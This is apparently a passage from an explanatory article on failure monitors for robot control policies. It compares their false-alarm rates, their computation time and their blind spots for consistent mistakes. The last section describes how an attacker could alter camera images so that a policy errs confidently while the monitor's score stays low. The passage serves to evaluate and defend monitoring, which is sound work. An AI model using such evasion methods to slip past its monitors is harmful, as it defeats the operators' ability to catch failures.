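Balanced accuracy also does not account for how rare failures are. The VFD study's policies failed in roughly half of the LIBERO-Plus and real-robot attempts. If a better robot failed in 50 of 1,000 attempts, a monitor that flags 91 percent of failures and 35 percent of successes, like FIPER with its most sensitive threshold, would raise about 46 correct alarms and 332 false ones. With VFD's real-robot rates of 60 and 13 percent, it would raise 30 correct alarms and about 124 false ones. In both cases, at least four out of five alarms would be false.

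### How long a score takes

Römer and colleagues measured how much time VFD adds to SmolVLA, which takes 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk on an Nvidia RTX 5090. The standard version, with two policies, four flow times and eight candidate chunks, adds 89 milliseconds and has a balanced accuracy of 0.73 on the real robot. Using one flow time and one chunk reduces the added time to 32 milliseconds and the accuracy to 0.70. With a randomly perturbed copy of the first policy in place of the second, VFD adds 29 milliseconds and its accuracy is 0.68. Four trained policies raise accuracy to 0.78 but add 251 milliseconds.

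In the CoMP study, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found that VFD took 1.8 seconds per decision with π0.5. They used an older A100 card, 16 random variations of the last layer, five candidate chunks and 11 flow times. π0.5 is also a much larger model than SmolVLA, but size can't explain the whole difference, because VFD still took 1.1 seconds with SmolVLA. They did not time the other factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The CoMP study also reports the time per decision, while the other study reports only the time added to the policy.

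CoMP took 1.85 seconds with π0.5 and 3.4 seconds with SmolVLA, whose chunks have five times as many values. Every method in this study that works from a single trained policy took at least half a second. Other kinds of score can be much faster. In the FAIL-Detect study, logpZO took at most 0.04 seconds on an Nvidia A6000 card. Denoising acceleration should add almost no time, because it reuses velocities the policy has already computed. STAC took 1.45 seconds in the FAIL-Detect study because it sampled 256 chunks, so the study left it out of its tests on real robots.

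If the robot keeps moving during the half second it takes to compute a score, an arm travelling at 25 centimetres per second moves 12.5 centimetres, enough to knock over the mug before an alarm can stop it. At 30 commands per second, the robot executes 15 commands in that time. A score that takes 1.8 seconds would arrive after SmolVLA's real robots had finished an entire chunk of 50 actions. The robot could instead wait for the score before starting each chunk, but then it would pause at every decision and react later to changes in the scene.

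When a failure develops slowly, waiting for the score to rise above the threshold usually takes longer than computing it. On the real arm, VFD's correct alarms came on average about halfway through the longest attempt, and a faster graphics card would hardly make them earlier. Averaging the score over a window of decisions reduces false alarms but can delay the alarm further.

### Confident mistakes and a second kind of monitor

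A score that measures uncertainty can't detect a mistake the policy makes consistently, such as always aiming 3 centimetres too far right. Comparing several trained policies helps only if they make different mistakes. The VFD study made its generalist policies by fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times, so an error from pretraining could remain in every copy. Römer and colleagues also warn that a scene may look simple to a policy but still be difficult, for example because of how objects behave when they touch.

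Observation-based scores can catch some of these mistakes if the scene is unfamiliar. In a familiar scene, the monitor needs information about the result of the action. Sentinel gets this information from a vision-language model that checks video for progress. In the task where two robots cover an object with a cloth, STAC misses many failures, but the video shows that the object is still uncovered.

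Such a model responds slowly, and it can recognise a lack of progress only after the mistake has visible effects. FIPER's developers consider this kind of monitoring unsuitable for early warnings, and Xu and colleagues left it out of their comparison to keep the monitor fast. It suits failures that develop slowly, such as a robot that keeps folding a towel it no longer holds. Letting either monitor stop the robot catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Two monitors that each have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent can together interrupt up to 10 percent of successful attempts. FIPER requires both of its scores to be high, which reduces false alarms but catches fewer failures.

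### Deliberately altered observations

The changes in these experiments resemble accidents, such as a moved camera, different lighting or an unfamiliar object. The person who disturbed the task by pulling the towel in the FAIL-Detect study did not try to keep the monitor's score low. An attacker who can alter the scene or the camera image might try to keep it low, and conformal calibration offers no protection against this because it limits only false alarms on ordinary successes.

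The risk is plausible because the scores come from neural networks, and small, carefully chosen changes to an image can greatly change a network's output. An altered image might make the policy confidently choose the wrong action, so that its samples agree and its denoising path stays straight. A novelty score might still detect the alteration, unless the attacker also accounted for that score. A progress monitor with its own camera would probably be harder to deceive at the same time as the policy, although its model could have other weaknesses. Measuring the risk would require tests in which attackers know how the monitor works and alter the observations while trying to avoid an alarm. The accuracies reported above don't predict how a monitor would perform in such a test.
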